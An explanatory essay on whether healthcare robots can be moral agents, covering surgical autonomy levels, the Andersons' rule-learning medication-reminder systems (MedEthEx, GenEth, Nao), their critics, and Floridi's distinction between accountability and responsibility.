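# Moral agency in healthcare robots: whether machines can make ethical decisions and who is responsible for them

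## Healthcare robots and what it means to be a moral agent

A healthcare robot is a physical machine that senses and acts in surgery, nursing, rehabilitation or home care. Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that artificial intelligence can be entirely software, whereas a robot senses the physical world and exerts force on it through parts such as grippers and wheels. A program that reads X-rays is therefore not a robot, though it raises some of the same moral questions. Some robots use no artificial intelligence.

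Hospitals and care homes now use robots for work that surgeons, nurses and carers used to do without them. Philosophers, engineers and clinicians ask whether such a robot could be a moral agent, meaning a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong as its own. They also ask who is responsible when a robot harms a patient. The answers depend largely on what the robots do, which is usually less than people expect from the word "robot".

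### What the machine decides and what a person decides

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, concede that there is no agreed definition of a care robot. They count any device that assists staff within a care practice, including surgical arms, delivery carts, machines that retrain stroke patients' limbs, robots that remind people to take their pills, and Paro, a robot seal that keeps people company.

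The best-known surgical robot is da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console and moves the controls, and the robot's arms reproduce the movements inside the patient. The machine scales the movements and filters out hand tremor, as *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) explains, but the surgeon makes every decision about where to cut. Robots for joint, spine and brain surgery, such as Mako, Mazor and ROSA, use scans to help keep an instrument on a planned path or inside a boundary. A few machines do more. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes TSolution One, which drafts a plan to fit the patient's anatomy and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. The surgeon must review the plan before the milling starts.

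Some healthcare robots control parts of how a task is carried out, while staff decide what the task is. TUG, a delivery robot, carries sheets and medications around a hospital. It finds its own way, but staff decide what it carries and for whom. In rehabilitation, a therapist sets the training plan, and a powered exoskeleton can adjust from moment to moment how much it helps the patient's leg.

Robots that talk to patients come closer to clinical judgment. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial in which a ward robot gave 229 surgical patients education, support and basic triage (an initial sorting by urgency). Clinical staff wrote the robot's scripts, supervised any escalation and remained responsible for care. The trial showed that a ward can run such a robot without substantial ill effects, but the robot had only limited effects on patients' engagement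 and how good they thought their care was.

Paro and the reminder robots perform simpler tasks. Paro responds to touch and sound, and a carer decides who spends time with it. A reminder robot announces when a dose is due, following a schedule based on a clinician's prescription, and has nothing to decide as long as the patient takes the pill.

### The levels of surgical autonomy

Machine autonomy is the extent to which a machine selects and carries out actions without human direction. It does not imply free will, and it is unrelated to patient autonomy, which is a patient's right to decide about their own treatment. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted that self-driving cars had defined levels of automation but medical robots did not, and they proposed six levels that are now the usual measure of autonomy in surgery.

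| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A tele-operated surgical arm such as da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot guides or steadies; the person keeps continuous control | A surgical tool with "virtual fixtures", software limits on where it can move |
| 2, task autonomy | A person starts a specific task; the robot performs it while the person monitors | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
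| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates a plan; a person chooses or approves it | TSolution One |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | No agreed example; Yang and colleagues imagine a "robotic resident" |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

Dental implant robots show the step from level 1 to level 2. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, at level 1 the clinician holds the drill throughout while the robotic arm steadies it and limits its motion. At level 2 the arm drills the hole itself, following a plan made before the operation, and the clinician supervises. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters more for ethics because the robot goes from proposing medical decisions to making them. Even so, Yang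 and colleagues thought the treating physician would remain largely in control up to level 4.

Surgical robots in clinical use are mostly near the bottom of the scale. Lee and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. Their version of the scale starts at 1, so tele-operated machines like da Vinci are at level 1 rather than 0. The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, and the newest of them was first cleared in 2015. Only two of the 49 had machine learning in their FDA submissions, and it helped with tasks like steering the camera and taking measurements.

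That count covers one country and stops in December 2023. Later reviews give no reason to think the picture has changed much, although they are not all independent of that count. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (August 2026) cites Lee and colleagues for its statement that no level 4 or 5 device has reached the clinic. Wu and colleagues (July 2026) also find that most deployed surgical robots operate at low levels. The trials they list include an automatic repair of the aorta, which succeeded in all four patients, with a surgeon supervising and deciding beforehand when to take over. Experimental systems have done more under controlled conditions, but *The robotic PIANO* cautions that this does not show that a machine could manage a whole operation or a patient.

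Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, read the scale differently. They put laser eye surgery at level 4, because the lasers cut in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. They also put bone milling at level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. They argue that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at level 5 "in all but name", since these devices sense the heart and act on it for years with no clinician in the loop.

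The dispute is about what the levels measure. If they measure who or what does the cutting, Gumbs and colleagues have a point, and medicine accepted highly autonomous machines some time ago. But the 2017 definition of level 4 depends on whether the machine makes medical decisions, and the eye laser makes none, because the surgeon chose the correction before the laser fired. The pacemaker is harder to classify because it does select, beat by beat, whether to act. Yet hardly anyone would say that it considers what would be good for the patient, which suggests that a machine can be highly autonomous in the engineer's sense and have no claim to moral agency.

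### A refused medicine and four principles

Clinicians often reason about hard cases with four principles, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Respect for autonomy includes accepting a patient's refusal of treatment. Beneficence is the duty to benefit the patient, and nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid harming them. Justice requires a fair distribution of care and its burdens.

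Suppose a robot brings a woman her tablets at home each morning, and one day she refuses them. The robot can remind her again later, notify a clinician, or accept the refusal. Beneficence favors another reminder, since the doctor prescribed the drug to help her. Nonmaleficence favors notifying a clinician if a missed dose could injure her. Patient autonomy favors accepting her refusal, because repeated reminders can turn into pressure and notifying a clinician discloses a choice she may have wanted to keep private. Justice is also relevant, because a nurse who answers an alert for every skipped tablet has less time for other patients.

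How the principles balance depends on the drug and, at least as much, on the patient's reasons for refusing it. Skipping a vitamin hardly matters, while skipping a blood thinner may lead to a stroke. She may have weighed the side effects and decided against the drug, the tablets may make her sick in a way her doctor could fix, or she may be confused and think she has already taken them. Patient autonomy protects a considered decision much more strongly than a confused one, but she may give the robot the same one-word refusal in each case.

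More medical knowledge would help the robot with only some of this. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) defines an ethical issue as one that calls for a value judgment and that facts or experience alone cannot settle. Even with an exact figure for the risk of a missed dose, the robot would still need a way to weigh that risk against the woman's right to run it. Its designers cannot avoid the problem by having it do nothing, because that would mean accepting her refusal. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) observes that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. Some researchers have programmed robots to make this kind of choice by applying ethical principles.

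### Moral agents, and four meanings of "responsible"

Whether a robot that makes the choice is a moral agent depends partly on the definition, and philosophers' definitions differ widely. According to Kenneth Himma, as Tolmeijer and colleagues report his view, an agent must have intentional mental states (states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires) that can produce actions. A moral agent must also be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Himma thinks all this requires consciousness. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require less. They hold an agent morally accountable for anything that it is the source of and that can be morally assessed, and they require the right mental states only for moral *responsibility*. The tablet robot is not even an agent under Himma's definition unless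 it has a mind, but under Floridi and Sanders's it might be accountable for keeping quiet about a refusal without being responsible for anything.

The word "responsible" also has several meanings. Imagine that the woman refuses her blood thinner every day for a week, the robot accepts each refusal and tells nobody, and she has a stroke. One person asking who is responsible might want to know what caused the stroke. The robot's silence may well be part of the cause, just as a storm can be responsible for a power cut. Another might want to know whose job it already was to look after her medication, perhaps the community nurse's. A third might want to know who deserves blame, such as a manager who knew the danger and switched off the alerts to save staff time. A lawyer would ask who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate her, and a company can owe compensation even if nobody did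 anything blameworthy.

Writers on surgical robots often overlook these differences. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* describes the surgeon as still ultimately responsible for the patient's safety, which most naturally refers to the surgeon's role. This does not imply that the surgeon deserves blame for a software fault she could not have detected, or that she must pay compensation for it.

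Moral agency also bears on what counts as good care. Van Wynsberghe, drawing on the care ethicist Joan Tronto, argues that good care requires attentiveness, competence, room for the patient to respond, and a moral agent who can take responsibility. Read strictly, this seems to rule robots out, but Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe resist that conclusion by dividing activities into parts. Some parts aim at a result outside the activity, such as getting a patient from bed to wheelchair, and a robot may take these over. Other parts matter for their own sake, such as the trust that grows between nurse and patient during the lift. In the case of the refused tablet, announcing that a dose is due has an outside goal, while finding out why the patient said no looks much more like care of the second kind.

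### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four grades of ethical agent, and people who build ethical machines still cite them. An ethical-impact agent affects people for better or worse without doing anything ethical itself. TUG is one, because a porter whose rounds it takes over may need another job. An implicit ethical agent has no ethics in its program, but its designers have built it for safety or reliability. An example is a surgical robot whose software boundary keeps the saw away from healthy tissue. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose what to do. A reminder robot would qualify if it weighed the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and can justify them, as a nurse can when she explains why she stopped pressing a patient to take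 a drug.

Whether a robot is an implicit or explicit moral agent depends on how it reaches its decisions, so its behavior alone may not reveal which it is. A robot with the fixed instruction "remind twice, then call the clinic" could act exactly like one that weighs duties against each other. The first robot's designers may have thought hard about patient autonomy when they chose two reminders, but the robot does none of that reasoning itself, so it is an implicit agent.

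Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that an autopilot, a standard example of an implicit ethical agent, may not be an agent at all. His top category, the full ethical agent, raises another problem because it combines the ability to judge and justify with the consciousness, free will and intentionality that people are supposed to have. A machine might one day give good reasons for leaving the woman alone and still have no inner life, and Moor's categories don't determine whether it would be a full ethical agent.

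Disagreement about healthcare robots comes down to three questions. Can a machine make ethical decisions, or does it only carry out decisions its designers made in advance? Can it answer for what it did, as a nurse would have to if a patient's daughter asked why nobody had called? And who should have the final say when a patient refuses a drug and a machine has to respond? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could believe that a robot would handle the refusal better than a tired nurse, yet deny that it could ever answer for the result. Someone else could expect machines to become full ethical agents eventually and still want a clinician to decide for now.

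## The view that robots can make ethical decisions by applying agreed principles

Since the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have been building machines that choose what to do by applying ethical principles. Moor calls such machines explicit ethical agents. The Andersons' main example from the start has been a patient who refuses treatment.

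Anderson and Anderson begin their case with how much ethicists agree on. They think ethics seems to be all dispute because the disputes get the attention. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* compares this to the news, where disasters crowd out happier stories. They argue that in a particular case, most ethicists would agree on which features matter and what ought to happen. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) adds that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. A medication robot also needs much less than a complete moral theory, because it faces only a few kinds of situation.

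If ethicists agree on enough cases, a learning program can search for a principle that fits all their judgments, and a robot can then apply that principle to cases nobody foresaw. The Andersons argue in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010) that designers could never write an instruction for every situation, and that keeping robots away from anything ethically sensitive would prevent much of the good they could do. A robot with an explicit principle can also explain its choices by citing the part of the principle that determined each one and the approved cases that support that part. The Andersons don't think a lack of emotion disqualifies a machine. They point out that emotion often leads people to act badly, and that a machine might take a patient's feelings into account without having any of its own.

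Anderson and Anderson limit the claim in two ways. They hold that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists truly disagree. In *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* (2015), they also call a robot guided by a principle an ethical agent but hold its human designers responsible for what it does.

### MedEthEx, an adviser for clinicians

The Andersons first tried utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their program Jeremy, which scored each person's pleasure from 2 down to −2, multiplied the score by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for likelihood, and added up the results. The arithmetic was easy, but most ethicists think the theory permits acts it shouldn't, such as killing one person to save five.

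The team turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that each duty binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case and left that to intuition. The team thought this would let people rationalize whatever they wanted to do.

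MedEthEx was an attempt to supply the procedure for one kind of case. A health professional recommends a treatment, a competent adult refuses it, and the professional must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The program compares the two actions on three duties: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. It scores the first two from −2 to +2. On autonomy, trying again scores −1, accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2. Neither action scores −2 on autonomy, because neither forces treatment on the patient. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

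These scales allow 18 different cases, and MedEthEx learned from four:

- A man refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of a long-held religious belief. The professional should accept.
- A man refuses a drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard a false rumor about its safety. The professional should accept, since so little is at stake.
- A man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is free of it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The professional should try again.
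- A man resigned to life as an outcast refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face. The professional should try again.

The program used these verdicts to derive the principle that a professional should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or give up a large benefit.

A simpler program might give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores. Anderson and colleagues say this cannot capture how the duties relate, and two of their training cases show why. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights of avoiding harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores 3 higher on autonomy and 4 lower on each of the other duties, so the approved verdict requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *b*). In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores 2 higher on harm and on benefit and 2 lower on autonomy, so the verdict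 requires *h* + *b* > *a*. Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has any positive weight. In the ethicists' verdicts, a fully autonomous refusal works more like a veto than a heavily weighted duty.

For the woman who refuses her blood thinner, the decision can depend on one point of the autonomy score. In an example with invented values, a missed dose risks severe harm, so trying again scores +2 on nonmaleficence and accepting her refusal scores −2. If she has weighed the side effects and decided against the drug, accepting scores +2 on autonomy, and the principle favors accepting even at the risk of a stroke. If she is confused, accepting scores only +1, and the principle favors trying again. MedEthEx cannot determine whether she is confused. The health professional answers its questions, and it converts the answers into scores.

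### From adviser to robot

Anderson and Anderson (2008) applied the approach to eldercare in *ETHEL*. EthEl was to be a system that reminds people to take their medicine. This changes the problem, because no clinician is there to read the system's advice and make the choice. By 2010 the Andersons had put an ethical principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find the patient, bring the medication, talk to her, and email an overseer if she did not take it. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by such a principle.

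The robot Nao had no drug information of its own. According to *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), the overseer, typically a doctor, had to enter when the dose was due, the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable), how many hours that harm would take to develop, the most good the drug could do, and how many hours would pass before that benefit was lost. From these inputs, the robot calculated how far each action satisfied or violated each duty as time passed. It issued a reminder once reminding became preferable to staying quiet. It notified the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit, so it would never notify anyone about a vitamin. Reminding too often or notifying too early counted against patient autonomy.

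Nao's principle, as Scientific American printed it, was to challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The earlier adviser, MedEthEx, also required that the refusal be less than fully autonomous, and this condition decided the matter. Nao's principle omits it and assumes that the patient is a competent adult. MedEthEx would have accepted the religious man's refusal of his antibiotic, whereas Nao would have emailed his doctor. That may be defensible, since an email is not forced treatment and the doctor can still accept the refusal, but Nao's response does not depend on whether the refusal is considered or confused.

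### How GenEth learns a principle

The designers of MedEthEx had chosen its duties and scales in advance. GenEth, the Andersons' next program, starts with neither and builds them up in a dialogue with an ethicist. It represents everything as whole numbers:

- A feature is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or benefit. Its number is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent.
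- A duty is an obligation to maximize or minimize a feature. Its number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it.
- An action is a tuple, meaning an ordered list, of its duty values.
- A case is the difference between two actions. GenEth subtracts the values of the worse action from those of the action the ethicist approved. Subtracting the other way round gives a rejected case, which the principle must exclude.
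- A principle is one or more sets of lower bounds. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every bound in at least one set.

GenEth finds the bounds with inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. It starts with bounds so low that every case passes, then raises them until no rejected case does. If this also excludes an approved case, GenEth starts another set of low bounds and raises them until they exclude every rejected case but still admit the missing one. It stops when the sets together cover all the approved cases and none of the rejected ones.

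Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH* (2013), consider a robot that must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses medicine. The tuples below give values for the duties to minimize harm, maximize benefit and respect autonomy, in that order, with 0 for a duty that is not involved.

| If the patient misses the dose | Notify | Do not notify | Approved action | Approved minus rejected |
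|---|---|---|---|---|
| She will come to harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | Notify | (2, 0, −2) |
| She will be a little less comfortable | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Do not notify | (0, −2, 2) |
| Debilitating symptoms will continue | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Notify | (0, 4, −2) |

At first, the ethicist entered only the harm in the first case. The approved difference was 2 and its reverse was −2. A lower bound of −2 allows both, so GenEth raised the bound to −1 to exclude the reverse.

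In the second case, the ethicist preferred not to notify, although the only feature entered, benefit, favored notifying. GenEth therefore prompted for any other relevant feature, and the ethicist added respect for autonomy. The old bound on harm was now too loose, since the reverse of the second case has a harm difference of 0 and would satisfy it. GenEth raised the bound to 1, but this excluded the second case itself, so it needed a further set of bounds to include that case.

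The third case originally had exactly the same values as the second but the opposite verdict. The ethicist removed the contradiction by stretching the benefit scale from ±1 to ±2. The result was the published medication principle, under which notifying is preferable if any one of these holds:

- It does better on harm by at least 1.
- It does better on benefit by at least 3.
- It does worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

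The same three tests, with the subtraction reversed, show whether not notifying is preferable.

### A painkiller, a blood thinner and a silent patient

Suppose the woman refuses a mild painkiller. The published values for a drug that only adds comfort seem to fit, so notifying minus not notifying is (0, 2, −2). Notifying fails all three tests because it prevents no harm, its advantage of 2 on benefit is below the required 3, and it is worse by 2 on autonomy, where the limit is 1. Not notifying minus notifying is (0, −2, 2), which passes the third test, so the robot accepts her refusal.

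If the drug is her blood thinner, the published values for a harmful omission apply, and notifying differs from not notifying by (2, 0, −2). Notifying passes the first test. Not notifying, at (−2, 0, 2), fails every test because it is worse by 2 on harm. The robot notifies the overseer, and if the woman objects, it can cite the first test and the approved case behind it. But that test has no bound on autonomy, so neither the strength of her refusal nor her reasons can change the decision.

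The Andersons then tried a harder case. The drug again offers only a little comfort, but this time the patient does not answer. Her silence scores the same on harm, benefit and autonomy as the refused painkiller, so under the three tests the robot would leave her alone, even though she may have collapsed. The ethicist wanted the robot to notify the overseer. GenEth detected that two cases with identical values had opposite verdicts, and the ethicist resolved the contradiction by adding a duty to maximize interaction. Notifying the overseer scores 2 points higher on that duty, which satisfies a new test requiring an advantage of at least 1, so the robot now notifies the overseer.

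This shows GenEth's value as a tool for ethicists, because the clash revealed exactly where their list of features was incomplete. It is more worrying for a robot at work. The contradiction came to light because a person already knew the right answer. A robot using the three-test principle in the woman's bedroom would have detected no contradiction and treated hers as a routine case of a minor drug not taken.

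### The eldercare robot and the "Ethical Turing Test"

The Andersons later gave a robot more actions to choose from. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) describe a Nao robot with six possible actions: charge its battery, remind, engage with the patient, warn, notify, or look for a task. The robot registers ten conditions, such as a low battery, a refused medicine or an ignored warning, and uses them to fill in a table scoring each action on seven duties. It then ranks the actions using the principle and carries out the best one. In their example, the robot gives a reminder, which scores 1 on honoring commitments. Every other action scores −1 on that duty, and notifying also scores −2 on autonomy. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report both simulated and physical versions.

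The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test to check GenEth's principles. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's, and the Andersons compared GenEth's choices with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 questions on four subjects: medication reminders, whether to press a patient to reconsider a treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88 percent, and a majority gave the same answer as GenEth on every question.

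The figure somewhat overstates GenEth's performance. About 60 percent of the questions were cases it had trained on, and one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with it every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 percent. That is still far better than guessing between two actions, but four outside ethicists are a small panel.

Disagreements were most common over whether to press a patient to reconsider treatment, which is the question MedEthEx was built to answer. Anderson and Anderson respond that this subject is ethically sensitive and that nobody is likely to hand it to a machine, whereas agreement on medication reminders was particularly clear. That conclusion seems right by their own rule, but it also means that the agreement they rely on is strongest where the least is at stake. The case of the refused tablet is hard to assign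 to either subject, because deciding whether to remind the patient again is partly deciding whether to press her to reconsider.

### METHAD and what came after

Lukas Meier and colleagues returned to the idea of an adviser in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), which presents METHAD, a software program without a body. Like MedEthEx, it works with beneficence, nonmaleficence and patient autonomy, but it covers a wider range of clinical dilemmas and uses a different method, a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a network in which the links between factors have strengths, so that a change in one factor raises or lowers others by degrees. The team used machine learning to adjust the network on a training set of clinical cases. They compared its output with ethicists' judgments and called the first results promising, but they presented METHAD as a proof of concept and asked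 whether anyone should entrust clinical ethics to a machine.

METHAD's gradations suit medicine better than GenEth's jumps from 1 to 2, but its explanations are less clear-cut. One bound and one case can explain a GenEth decision, while a METHAD decision comes from many network links acting together.

The Andersons' machines and METHAD are now more history than current practice. Companion robots have since taken a different approach. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, Intuition Robotics' tabletop companion for isolated older people who live alone, as one of a class of robots built on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. Such a robot can talk with the woman about why she does not want her tablets, which Nao could hardly do. But a language model does not by itself contain a short list of bounds that an ethicist could read and correct.

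### Who chooses the numbers?

In GenEth's medication example, the ethicist set the score for the benefit of relieving debilitating symptoms at 2 because a score of 1 gave the wrong verdict. The Andersons describe this openly, and it shows that the score reflects a moral judgment rather than a measurement. For each new drug, someone has to judge whether the benefit is small or considerable, and that judgment largely determines the principle's verdict.

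The Andersons could fairly reply that a nurse must make the same judgment, and that it is better written down. They claim that when ethicists disagree, GenEth can show whether they see different features, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. This seems to me the most convincing benefit of the approach, though it helps the people writing the principle and would remain even if no robot ever used it.

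The principle can also contradict itself. Suppose, again with invented values, that the person the robot notifies is a relative who bullies the woman over missed doses, and that the drug would do her considerable good. Subtracting the values for not notifying from those for notifying might then give (−2, 4, −2), which passes the benefit test. Subtracting in the other order gives (2, −4, 2), which passes the harm test. Each action is then preferable to the other, so the robot cannot rank them. GenEth guarantees consistency only for the cases it has trained on, so the Andersons call its verdicts on new cases provisional. An ethicist who thought of the bullying relative could add him as a case and repair the principle.

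Some omissions would produce even less warning. The medication principle has no separate duty to protect privacy, so telling a doctor and telling a daughter count the same unless somebody adjusts the autonomy score. It has no duty of justice either, so the decision to call the nurse does not take her other patients into account. Anderson and colleagues left justice out of MedEthEx and hoped to add it later if bioethicists agreed about it.

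### Does agreement show that the robot is right?

A robot that agrees with ethicists 88 percent of the time may also share their mistakes. Anderson and colleagues note that medicine used to give doctors much more say over patients than it does now. If GenEth had been trained on the verdicts of an earlier, more paternalistic generation, it could have produced an equally consistent and complete principle, and a panel from that generation might have scored it highly. The test can show that a principle departs from current professional opinion, but not that the opinion itself is wrong.

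This objection is weaker than it first appears, because nobody can directly check moral verdicts against the moral facts. A hospital that trains a nurse also relies on what experienced colleagues think. Unlike the robot, though, the nurse can come to doubt what they taught her. The Andersons borrow the method of reflective equilibrium from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people compare principles with cases and revise either when they conflict. In GenEth the ethicist does the revising, and the robot only applies the resulting principle.

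The test also leaves out the work of noticing a case's ethical features, because the ethicists and the program both received cases that somebody had already described. Anderson and Anderson suggest that agreement would rise if the questions pointed more clearly to those features. It probably would, but noticing them is a large part of what a good nurse does at the bedside, and a nurse who hears the woman's one-word refusal has to identify them without that help.

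### Are there good reasons to build such machines?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins attack the project from another side in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They ask why anyone should want robots with moral reasoning in the first place, and they find the usual answers weak:

- Machine ethicists say such robots are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a robot can work in a morally charged place without doing any moral reasoning, and that people can choose where to put it.
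- Moral reasoning is supposed to prevent harm. They regard this as a matter of safety, which engineers can design for without calling it ethics.
- It is supposed to earn public trust. They think people need machines to be reliable, and that trust belongs with the humans behind them.
- It is supposed to stop people from using machines immorally. They worry about machines that overrule their users.
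- Machines might reason better than people do. That assumes we know which moral answers are correct.
- Building them might teach us about human morality. Researchers can pursue that without selling anything.

Their conclusion is about the burden of proof. Until machine ethicists offer better reasons, the development of commercial moral machines should go no further.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a joint reply led by Adam Poulsen and co-written by the Andersons, examines the reasons for building such machines one by one. The contributors do not share all of these reasons, but they agree that the scientific study of artificial moral agents has considerable value. This claim is weaker than the one under attack, since van Wynsberghe and Robbins direct their demand at commercial products. *Making Moral Machines* (2021), by Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, responds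 more directly. It argues that there are strong reasons to continue, responsibly, and that the useful question is which kinds of moral machine suit which settings.

On the whole, the medication robot example favors the critics. A doctor could write the published principle on an index card. It says to call someone if missing a dose is dangerous or gives up a large benefit, or if the patient does not answer, and otherwise to leave her alone. A robot with those fixed instructions would do nearly everything that GenEth's robot does, and its designers could call them a safety feature. But the instructions still involve an ethical choice. Whoever writes them has decided that danger outweighs a considered refusal, and the patient has as much reason to question that decision as she would if a robot had worked it out.

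The Andersons' case is stronger for the eldercare robot, whose six actions and seven duties produce far more combinations than anyone could list on a card. But the case for that robot is also less well tested, because the 2014 panel judged medication reminders and not the wider set of duties.

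## The view that a robot can be a moral agent without a human mind

The Andersons call a robot guided by a principle an ethical agent, but they leave responsibility with the people who design it. Floridi and Sanders (2004) had already separated agency from responsibility more fully in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They argue for a "mind-less morality", in which a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

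Floridi (2013) restates the argument in *The Ethics of Information* and explains its motive. Environmental ethics has greatly widened the range of things that people can wrong, but philosophers have done comparatively little to reconsider what can act wrongly.

### Agents at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent depends on how much detail an observer takes into account. They call a particular choice of detail a level of abstraction. If an agent is anything that changes its surroundings, an earthquake is an agent, so they add three conditions:

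- **Interactivity:** the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside. This is much less than the word usually means in philosophy.
- **Adaptability:** its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi's most useful example is Menace, a machine for playing tic-tac-toe that Donald Michie built from matchboxes. It has a box for each of 304 positions, and the colored beads in each box stand for the possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each of those beads with one more of the same color, and after a win, with three more. Eventually Menace stops losing.

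Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond and make its own moves, but cannot see it learn. Over a whole tournament its play improves, so Menace meets all three conditions and is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees fixed instructions for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace does not adapt and is not an agent. Floridi denies that this makes agency arbitrary, because people choose a level for a purpose and can be asked to justify the choice.

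The medicine-reminder robot interacts with the woman, and it is autonomous in this limited sense because it starts reminders on its own as time passes. But it follows the same rule however many mornings she refuses, so it is not adaptable and does not count as an agent. A robot driven by a language model that remembers what she said last week and changes its approach would look adaptable to her, but its engineer may see it as a fixed network with a growing store of text, much as Menace is a fixed set of instructions with a changing supply of beads.

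### How an agent becomes a moral agent

Floridi counts an action as moral if it can cause good or evil, and an agent as a moral agent if it can perform such actions. He imagines an observer watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Each monitors a patient, makes flexible decisions and revises its procedures when treatments succeed or fail. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is artificial. Floridi thinks an observer who can't tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

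An obvious objection is that the camera hides the difference between a human and a robot. A silent film of two people talking won't reveal that one speaks Italian and the other French, but that doesn't mean they speak the same language. Floridi answers that critics must name what the camera misses and show that moral agency needs it. He considers goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility. He argues that engineers can give machines goals, that nobody can directly inspect another agent's intentions, and that an adaptable machine is free in the practical sense that it could have acted differently. He admits that the objection about responsibility has real strength.

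Floridi uses a threshold to judge whether a machine is a *good* moral agent. Suppose a hospital thermostat tracks patients' well-being as well as the temperature. It is morally good if the gap between actual and desired well-being stays within an agreed limit. A reminder robot might need one limit on harm from missed doses and another on unwanted reminders. People have to set both limits, so the approach relies on the same kind of human judgment as the scores in GenEth.

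### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi answers the responsibility objection by separating accountability from responsibility. He argues that an agent without the right mental states can be accountable for what it does, but not responsible for it. For example, a search-and-rescue dog does good by finding a lost child, although the dog is only playing a game. Similarly, parents correct a toddler's behavior before the toddler is old enough to blame.

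He agrees that blaming a machine would be ridiculous. Holding it accountable means identifying it as the source of the harm and correcting it, disconnecting it or removing it permanently. If the reminder robot failed to report a week of refusals and the woman had a stroke, the clinic could take the robot out of her home and change its principle without proving that the robot meant harm. Its engineers would still be responsible for its design.

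This is sensible practice, but it doesn't obviously need the idea of a moral agent. Floridi compares re-engineering a machine to building higher banks along a river that floods, and nobody thinks the river is a moral agent. Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, object that the distinction seems to leave accountability without any meaning. A nurse who is accountable for a missed dose may have to face the patient's daughter and could lose her license, while a robot that feels nothing is not harmed by being switched off.

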